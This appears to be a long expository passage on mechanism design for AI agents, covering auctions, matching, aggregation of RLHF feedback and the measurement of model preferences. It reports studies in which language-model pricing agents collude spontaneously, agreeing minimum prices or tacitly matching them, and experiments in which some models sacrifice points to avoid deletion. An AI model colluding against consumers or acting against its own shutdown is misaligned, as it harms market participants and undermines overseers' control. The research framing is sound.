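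Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to schools in the order of their lists. Each school provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. An applicant loses nothing by trying a popular school first, because her next choice will still replace the applicant it is holding with her if she has higher priority. Ranking schools honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for applicants. The older Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final, so an applicant rejected by her first choice may find her second school full.

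| Rule | Honesty dominant for applicants? | Honest reports by agents | Honest reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship: applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: cancels priorities that block others without helping their holder | No | 87% | about 70% |
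| Top trading cycles: applicants trade their priorities | Yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance allow the closest comparison between agents and people, because both groups received the same instructions and preferences. Agents were far more honest than people under the strategyproof version. They were least honest under the Boston mechanism, where their lies usually benefited them. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, their lies often left them worse off.

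Strategyproofness did not fully predict honesty. Gemini was more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under top trading cycles, even though only top trading cycles is strategyproof. GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles. Agents were also less honest when the scenario involved jobs rather than schools, although the rules were identical.

Hoshino and colleagues noticed that agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. The agents had presumably learned both from their training data. This familiarity helps a designer who uses a well-known mechanism, but it makes the results a poor guide to how agents would behave under a new one.

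Asking agents simpler questions has not clearly helped in matching. Zhu and colleagues tested an obviously strategyproof version of deferred acceptance that asks applicants about one school at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku still got 16 of 194 answers wrong, while the other three models made three errors in total. A single explanation that a rejection only sends the applicant on to her next choice worked better, cutting the share of school pairs that agents listed in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%.

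### Agents that collude

Strategyproofness ensures that no bidder gains by lying while the others' bids stay fixed, but bidders may still gain by lying together. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $100 and $60. If both bid honestly, the first pays $60. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays nothing, and they can share the $60 saved.

The second-price rule even helps enforce the agreement. The first bidder still bids 100, so if the second cheats to win the item, he pays 100 for something worth 60 to him. In a first-price auction, the designated winner has to bid low to benefit, so her partner can outbid her at a low price.

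Language-model agents can collude on their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (January 2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly arrived at prices and profits above the competitive level, partly out of concern about starting a price war. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The result extends to auctions.

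Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar game with three to eight sellers, who all had the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, one agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

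Banning private messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, and agents may collude even if their principals never tell them to. Hadfield and Koh (2025) also suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high, which would let the firms collude through their supplier.

### Bidding against a copy

Agents built on the same model may act alike without any agreement. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of software work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If agents make the same mistake in an auction, the result can look like collusion. For example, if every bidder in a second-price auction underbids by 5 dollars, the bidder who values the item most still wins but pays the seller 5 dollars less, even though each underbid is a mistake on its own.

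An agent that knows it faces a copy has a harder problem. Suppose two identical agents each value an item at 100 dollars, and a coin toss breaks ties. If both bid 100, the winner pays 100 and neither gains. If both bid 0, each has an even chance of getting the item for nothing, which is worth 50 dollars on average. The table gives one agent's average gain:

| Agent's bid | Copy bids 0 | Copy bids 100 |
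|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Bidding 100 is dominant because it is at least as good in each column. But if the two agents run the same program on the same information, only the top-left and bottom-right outcomes can occur, and the agent prefers the top-left one.

Philosophers disagree about what it should do. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its action would bring about. The bids are sealed and simultaneous, so its own bid has no effect on the copy's. If $P(b)$ is the probability that the copy bids $b$, and $u(a,b)$ is the agent's gain from bidding $a$ against it, the agent maximises

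$$\sum_b P(b)\,u(a,b).$$

The probabilities are the same for every bid $a$, so bidding 100 cannot do worse. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the copy and uses conditional probabilities instead:

$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\,u(a,b).$$

If the copy is certain to make the same choice, bidding 0 is worth 50 and bidding 100 is worth nothing. If both agents choose between 0 and 100, and the copy matches the agent's bid with probability $c$ whichever bid the agent makes, bidding 0 is worth $50c$ and bidding 100 is worth $100(1-c)$, so the evidential agent bids 0 when $c$ is above two-thirds.

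Evidentialists point out that copies who follow evidential decision theory end up richer. Causal theorists reply that such an agent is lucky to have an opponent that bids 0, and would have done even better by bidding 100 against it. The same dispute arises in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, which David Lewis argued in 1979 was a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories.

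The proof of strategyproofness compares two bids against the same rival bid, while an evidential agent compares two cases in which the rival's bid changes along with its own. The theorem is still true, but an auction designer can't use it to predict how that agent will bid.

The copies do not need equal valuations either. Suppose they value the item at $100 and $60, and both bid 1% of their valuation. The first wins and pays 60 cents instead of $60. An independent bidder who values the item at $80 and bids honestly would prevent this by outbidding both copies. A minimum price would also limit the seller's loss.

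It is unclear whether current models reason in this way. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered their rewards. Acting alike therefore does not guarantee that copies cooperate. Fish and colleagues' study of price-setting agents is also inconclusive, because the agents could have kept prices up for a causal reason, the fear that cutting prices would lead rivals to cut theirs and start a price war.

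### One bidder under several names

In auction theory, each bidder normally has one identity, but a software agent can open a second account in seconds. The agent gains nothing from this in a single-item second-price auction, because a second bid under another name can only raise the price. In a VCG auction with several items, however, a bidder can sometimes profit from using fake identities.

Makoto Yokoo and co-authors studied fake identities in auctions in the early 2000s. Suppose A offers 10 dollars for two items together, and a second bidder values the pair at 9. If she bids honestly, A wins and pays 9. Now suppose she enters under two names, one offering 10 for the first item and the other offering 10 for the second. Their total of 20 beats A's offer, so both names win. Each name owes the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders get. Without the first name, the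 others could get at most 10, whether A or the second name won. With the first name present, the second name still gets 10, so the first name owes nothing. The same calculation gives zero for the second name. She gets both items for free, even though A values them more.

Under VCG, an agent's report cannot change the prices it faces. Bidding under several names can still help an agent, because the report made under one name can change the prices another name faces. A false-name-proof rule, under which extra names never help, must ensure that buying a bundle in pieces under several names is never cheaper than buying it under one.

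Selling everything as a single lot in a second-price auction achieves this, but it can reduce the total value. In the earlier example, where B and C offer 7 and 6 for one item each, VCG gives them the items for a total value of 13, while the single lot goes to A for a total value of 10. In the worst case, the single lot achieves half of the possible value with two items and a tenth with ten.

Yokoo and co-authors proved that no false-name-proof rule can always be efficient if bidders may have any valuations and losers pay nothing. A false-name-proof rule must also be strategyproof, because bidders can always choose to use only one name. Under these conditions, a strategyproof rule that is always efficient has to use the VCG payments, and the example shows that bidders can gain from false names under those payments. Later work by Atsushi Iwasaki, Yokoo and colleagues found that, under some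 mild conditions, no false-name-proof rule for $m$ items can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the best total value, which is two-thirds for two items and about 18% for ten.

The alternative is to make extra names expensive or impossible. An entry fee of 5 dollars per name would stop the bidder in the example, who would pay 10 dollars for two names to gain 9. It would also keep out honest bidders who expect to gain less than 5. Identity checks avoid that problem if they can establish whether two agents have the same principal. Albayaydh and Zhao note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, now uses signed cards to prevent impersonation. A signature can prove which agent sent a bid, but not whether that agent's principal also controls another bidder.

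### An auctioneer who may cheat

The auctioneer can use false names too, by inventing a rival bid just below the highest sealed bid in a second-price auction. In 2020, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li asked which auctions remove this temptation. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. For the sale of one item by a seller who wants the highest average revenue, they proved under standard assumptions that an auction can have only two of three properties:

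| Auction, with the best minimum price | Single sealed bid | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner knows her own bid and would notice if she were charged a different price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent a rival to raise the price, but risks losing the sale. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the best minimum price is 50. If the second-last bidder leaves at 60, the remaining bidder's valuation is between 60 and 100, and the auctioneer can sell to her for 60. If it instead uses a fake rival to push the price to 70, there is a 75% chance that she stays in, and average revenue falls to 52.50.

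This result depends on the minimum price. Without it, the second-last bidder might leave at 20. Pushing the price to 50 would then succeed 62.5% of the time and earn 31.25 on average, so the auctioneer would want to cheat.

The protection also depends on the auctioneer not knowing how high the last bidder will go. A platform that runs both the auction and her agent may be able to read her limit in the agent's instructions. If it sees that her limit is 100, it can have a fake rival stay in until 99 without risking the sale. She would be safer with an agent that runs outside the platform.

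Cryptography offers a way to keep sealed bids. In the standard scheme, each bidder first sends a code that commits it to a bid without revealing the figure, then reveals the bid later. Albayaydh and Zhao's proposed auction format adapts this idea but sends the auctioneer the figure along with the code, so bidders can't change their bids but the auctioneer can see them. Even when the figures stay hidden, the auctioneer could enter several fake commitments, such as 70, 80 and 90, and reveal only the one that raises the price most. Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2020 that requiring a deposit, which bidders forfeit if they fail to reveal their bids, can make such an auction both strategyproof and credible for some distributions of valuations.

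## Combining the reported preferences of several people in one AI system

People who share an AI system usually get the same behaviour from it, whereas bidders in an auction can win different items. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay share an office assistant and disagree about how detailed its answers should be. On a scale where higher numbers mean more detail, Dana's ideal setting is 2, Eli's is 5 and Fay's is 9. No setting suits all three, and each may exaggerate to get one closer to their ideal.

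### Averages and medians

If the assistant averages their reports and everyone is honest, the setting is 5.33. Fay can get exactly 9 by reporting 20, because $(2+5+20)/3 = 9$. Dana can then bring the average back to 2 by reporting −19, and the two could continue indefinitely. Limiting reports to the range from 0 to 10 stops this escalation. Dana reports 0, Eli 5 and Fay 10, the average is 5, and nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If Dana alone reported honestly, the setting would rise to 5.67, further from the 2 she wants.

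The median of the honest reports is 5, and it stays there if Fay reports 20. A lie can only move the median away from her ideal, as with the students' votes on where to put the whale skeleton. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who rate a chatbot's answer in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). If one rater thinks the answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median remains 6. Conitzer and colleagues credit the result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work. Novikov matches it with the "active expertise" mechanisms of Burkov's school in Moscow.

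The median rule needs single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose Fay likes 9 best but would rather have a brief answer than a medium one. If she honestly reports 9, the median is 5, which she likes least. If she reports 2, the median falls to 2, which she prefers to 5.

The median rule also works best in one dimension. Suppose the assistant can cover three topics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of three colleagues wants full coverage of a different topic and none of the others. The median for every topic is 0, so the assistant covers nothing. Setting each topic to one third would be closer to every colleague's ideal.

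### Training on comparisons as a vote

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human feedback, which usually consists of choices between two answers. From these choices they fit a reward model that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

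$$\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

When raters disagree, a single set of scores has to be a compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which compromise it is. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, the best fit satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\bigr] = \text{the share of comparisons that } y \text{ wins against a random alternative}.$$

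The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the scores rank answers by their win rates. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. It gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C.

| Comparisons | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| The two who like B best claim to prefer C to A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
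| Everyone is honest, with a slightly worse copy of B added | 73% | 80% | 0% |

The two raters make B the winner by lying about a single pair. In the last row, B wins without anyone lying, because the copy gives it one more easy opponent. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample.

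### What strategyproof training costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want to steer the trained system. In their model, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose the features are detail and friendliness, Dana cares only about detail, and Eli cares only about friendliness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. Dana's and Eli's rewards add up to 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so a system that maximises the total picks A. If Dana pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. The system then picks B, and Dana's actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

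They also prove that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody actually values and that only a poor answer has. In their construction the other raters have mild preferences, so the dishonest rater can outweigh them combined by reporting the strongest preference allowed. The dishonest rater would have much less power if the others also felt strongly.

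Preventing such lies can greatly reduce the raters' total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total. For example, suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice yields a total of 9.9, but a system that follows one rater yields only about 1. If rewards are never negative, picking a rater at random and following that person's preferences achieves at least $1/k$ of the best total on average, so without further assumptions, no strategyproof method has a better guarantee than random selection.

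Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

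If the weights were known exactly, the system would provide as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. If a rater likes a feature, lying about it could only change the sign of its median from positive to negative, so honesty would be a dominant strategy. With limited data, an estimation error can flip a sign, so a rater may still gain by lying. The most a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

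The assumption rules out trade-offs between features, such as the choice between A and B above. Suppose Dana's weights for detail and friendliness are 1 and 0.4, Eli's are 0.5 and 1, and Fay's are 0.5 and 0. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the system chooses A, although Dana slightly prefers B. If she reports 0 for friendliness, the friendliness median falls to 0 and the system chooses B.

The proof that the total reward approaches the best possible as raters are added also has a gap. It treats the median and the mean of a large group as nearly equal, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6. The algorithm provides the feature no matter how many raters there are, even though removing it would do more good in total. The median resists exaggeration because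 it leaves out how strongly raters feel, so it also leaves out strong preferences that they report honestly.

### Paying for influence

Payments can make people state the strength of their preferences honestly. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a text. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it first gives every possible next token a probability. Each advertiser $i$ supplies its own model, with probabilities $p_i(t)$, and a bid $b_i$. The auction draws the next token from the weighted average

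$$q(t) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Dütting and colleagues require that a higher bid never move the result away from what the bidder wants. They count one set of probabilities as better for a bidder than another only if every token's probability is at least as close to the bidder's preferred figure and on the same side of it. The weighted average meets this requirement, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which is also common in machine learning, does not. If two advertisers both want a token 50% of the time but disagree about the other tokens, averaging logarithms with equal bids can raise that token's probability to 56%, so a higher bid can make the result worse for the bidder.

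For any rule that meets the condition, they construct a payment like that of a second-price auction. Once the random draw is fixed, raising a bid changes the token at most once, to one the bidder wants more often. The bidder pays the lowest bid that would have caused the change, or nothing if its bid made no difference. If $Q(b)$ is the total probability of the tokens that would be too rare for the bidder's taste at a bid of zero, the average payment is

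$$z(b) = b\,Q(b) - \int_0^b Q(x)\,dx,$$

which is the payment formula for single-number types with $Q$ in place of the chance of winning.

Suppose the next word is either "flight" or "resort". An airline's model gives "flight" an 80% chance, a hotel's model gives it 20%, and the hotel bids 1 dollar. If the airline also bids 1 dollar, the chance of "flight" rises from 20% to 50%, and the airline pays 12 cents on average. If it bids 3 dollars instead, the chance rises to 65%, and it pays 38 cents on average.

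The auction assumes that advertisers submit their true models. If the airline submits a model that always writes "flight", it can bid 1 dollar and pay 15 cents for a 60% probability of that word. With its true model, it would have to bid 2 dollars and pay 26 cents for the same result. As in Fay's case, exaggerating works because the auction takes an average. Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could steer a whole text by distorting the probabilities of single tokens. That is reasonable for manipulation planned token by token, but an advertiser could simply tell its model to mention the brand more often.

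A test of the auction used a version of Google's Bard and two invented companies, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%, the weighted average produced advertisements for both companies. One offered a week at the resort "for just $1000", a price that appeared in neither company's instructions. With two competing hotels, the model sometimes mixed up the names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" that did not exist. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) raises another practical objection, that expressing preferences token by token takes more communication than bidding on a finished text.

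*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies payments to training itself. Several groups each report a reward model, and the payments make honest reporting a dominant strategy. In tests on Llama-2 7B, with one reward model for harmlessness and another for humour, a group could gain by misreporting without payments.

If the rewards in Dana and Eli's example are in dollars, VCG payments would charge Dana 50 cents for a lie that gains her only 25 cents. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. The payments also give more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

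### Learning from actions that have consequences

An agent can discourage lying without charging money. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the single-person assistance game to an agent that serves several people and maximises, for example, the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may try to mislead the agent. If the actions people use to teach the agent have little effect in themselves on those people's rewards, Gibbard's theorem applies and some of them will have a reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the agent learn from actions that do affect people's own rewards, so that lying can lower the liar's reward.

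Suppose an agent orders one lunch for three colleagues, choosing the option with the most votes and breaking ties at random. One of them, Fay, values Thai food at 0.5, Indian at 0.4 and pizza at 0.1. If one colleague votes for Indian and the other for pizza, an honest vote for Thai creates a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for Indian gets her 0.4, so she lies. If the agent instead bases its choice on what each person ordered for themselves the day before, Fay can mislead it only by eating Indian food when she would rather have Thai. She then gives up 0.1 to gain 0.07.

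In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much this helps in a vote with three people and three options. When voting has no consequences of its own, a third of all possible sets of values give a voter some reason to lie. When the voter's own result counts as much as the group's, the share falls to a ninth.

Watching people for longer discourages faking further. If Fay orders her own lunch more than 50 times before the agent makes a single choice for the group, she loses over 0.5 by faking more than a tenth of those orders, and the group lunch could be worth at most 0.5 to her. But if the agent will order 100 group lunches, it needs about 100 times as many observations for the same protection. The method therefore suits an agent that makes a few shared decisions among people who act for themselves every day, but is less suited to a chatbot that will answer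 millions of questions after its training.

The follow-up paper gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of teaching that requires no sacrifice from the teachers. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours.

A person's choices show what they like best but not how much they like it. If two colleagues slightly prefer Indian food and a third can hardly eat it, an agent sees only two orders for Indian food and one for something else. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an agent that observes only people's favourites can keep making the wrong choice for the group indefinitely.

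### Strength of preference and the unit of utility

Comparisons between answers have the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each rater makes one comparison, a population that doesn't care and one split evenly between strong opposing views both produce a 50–50 result.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss by dividing the best possible average utility by the average utility that training achieves. In the worst case, this ratio gets larger as raters more consistently pick the answer they like better, because inconsistent choices help reveal how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. A rater who picks A over B only 55% of the time probably cares little about the difference, while one who always picks A might care a little or a lot.

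Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, collecting two comparisons per rater instead of one is enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strong a preference is.

Even a complete utility function for each person doesn't settle how to add them up, because a developer still has to choose a common zero point and unit. Suppose Dana and Eli have these utilities for three options:

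| Option | Dana | Eli | Total if each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 | Total if each person's utilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

B wins on one scale and A on the other, although nobody's preferences have changed. Fickinger and colleagues use the scale in the last column. On that scale Eli loses influence because he likes two options, and he can get B by pretending to dislike C.

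*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied methods of combining expected-utility preferences all amount to adding up utilities and differ only in their implicit unit. The paper defines exactly what it means for two people's utilities to share a unit, but a developer still has to decide which unit is fair. Avoiding comparisons between people also limits which rules are possible. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule based only on rankings of three or more options can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that this limit changes when the rule may compare people's utilities.

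### Whether raters lie in practice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose an aggregation method deliberately, since training on human feedback already involves one. The choice can decide the result. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count picks C, instant-runoff voting picks A, and the ranked pairs rule picks B. They propose modelling each rater's preferences separately and then combining them by an explicit rule, which they expect to produce a fairer system that more people accept.

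There is little evidence so far that raters vote strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers, but that is a theoretical argument about incentives. The closest experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), concerns music recommendations. Researchers told half of the participants that their listening behaviour would shape their later recommendations, and told the other half only that it would help in learning people's tastes. Participants changed their behaviour according to how they thought the algorithm worked. However, they were trying to influence their own recommendations rather than competing with other people over a shared outcome.

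There is better evidence that many answers don't express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A strategyproof voting rule only removes the incentive to misstate a preference, and no voting rule can recover a preference that a rater doesn't have.

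When a company hires raters with no stake in the product, checking their consistency is probably more urgent than guarding against lies. This may change if developers follow Conitzer and colleagues' advice to seek feedback from the people their systems affect, because those people have much more to gain from exaggerating.

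## Asking an AI system about its own preferences

Researchers have begun to ask language models what they want, both because an agent with its own aims may pursue them at its principal's expense and because people may owe an AI system some consideration if it can be better or worse off. But a model may have no settled preference to report, as is sometimes the case with the people who rate its answers.

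### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each prompt ten times in most experiments and swapped the order of the options, so each pair produced a percentage rather than a single choice. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program picked the most informative pairs.

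They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, $d$, and on the combined spread of the two curves, $s$:

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x) - \mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y).$$

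Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utility of a gamble matched the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility requires, and found a closer match for larger models. This check is somewhat informative because the gamble's utility is fitted from separate comparisons, and the fitting does not push it towards the average.

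The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the rate is

$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}.$$

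A model that hardly responds to the number of lives has a small $a$, so even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

### Wording, order and the option not to choose

A model's apparent preference may depend on which answers the question allows. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o ranked lives by country on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but valued all lives equally on a five-point scale that had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option to answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked for their stated preferences, they chose such answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

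The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options. For horizons of one to five years, some model families often reversed their choice when the two options swapped places.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with new phrasing and labels, and in the middle of long software logs, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. They interpret a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. Averaging over both orders of the options turns its answers into an even split, and this averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

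These controls support the broad ranking better than the fine distinctions. The list ranges from a kayak to an asteroid strike, so the correlation can stay high even if comparisons between closely ranked items reverse. An even split could also mean that the model has no ranking at all. However, an agent that must decide whom to help first can't answer "neutral", so a leaning that appears only in forced choices could still affect its actions.

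### Points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models respond to how much is at stake for them. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise points but warned that picking 3 would bring a consequence, such as shutdown, deletion, closer human oversight or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at each level.

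A model that dislikes deletion should pick 3 at low levels and stop picking it at some point as the level rises. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, one showed a smooth change of this kind and four showed a clean switch. Another 17 showed a weak or irregular response, and 26 showed no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid even the lowest level of deletion but made no trade-off for the other five consequences. The researchers also told models that this was the final round, to test whether they avoided deletion only to keep earning points. The answers did not change as that explanation predicts.

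Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack a unified preference structure. But their classification is so strict that a single reversal between neighbouring levels rules out the top two classes. GPT-4o's response to limits on its capabilities therefore counts as weak, even though its choices shifted by up to 90 percentage points. A model that always picks 3 may also just be following the instruction to maximise points, especially if it doubts that picking a number in a game will get it deleted.

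### Models' attitudes to risk

A stable attitude to risk should appear in more than one kind of decision. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through wind, judging how urgently patients need care, and dividing up an investment portfolio. Participants also rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared how boldly each participant acted at the same rating. This helps to distinguish a model that rates the danger as low from one that rates it as high and takes the risk anyway.

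Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the others, which is not statistically significant. The claim of a general trait depends on leaving out the one model that contradicts it. In the drone task, participants rated the danger after the flight, so the rating could not have guided their decisions. People varied much more in boldness than the models did.

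*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured models' certainty equivalents by having them choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models also gave steadier answers. Changes in wording, order or format hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by as much as 1.46 tokens.

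Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arise because newer models calculate the average payoff and act on it. The calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question, so consistent answers need not reflect a stable preference. The behavior of older models supports this explanation, since they came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason in writing first or see all the guaranteed amounts together.

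The same gamble produced different answers depending on who would receive the tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

However, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-averse when money gambles were large. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, it became willing to give up about 8% of that payoff for certainty. The share that Claude Opus 5 would give up rose from about 5% to 15%.

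Some choices that look cautious may not reflect risk aversion. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." If that is true, its attitude to risk can't be inferred from this choice, because calculating a certainty equivalent requires assuming that more of the good is better. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

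Models also made choices that didn't match their written reasoning. Most models had stated an average payoff in at least 93% of the cases where they chose the option with the lower average, and the stated average was rarely wrong. Older models in particular often calculated the average correctly but then chose based on the details of the story.

### What an honest answer would require

Paying a person for one randomly drawn answer works because she gets what she chose. An experimenter can do something similar for a model by carrying out its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they picked. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, and the preferences of more capable models were stronger and more coherent. Such choices are better evidence than hypothetical answers, because earlier work cited in the paper found a substantial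 gap between the values models state and the actions they choose.

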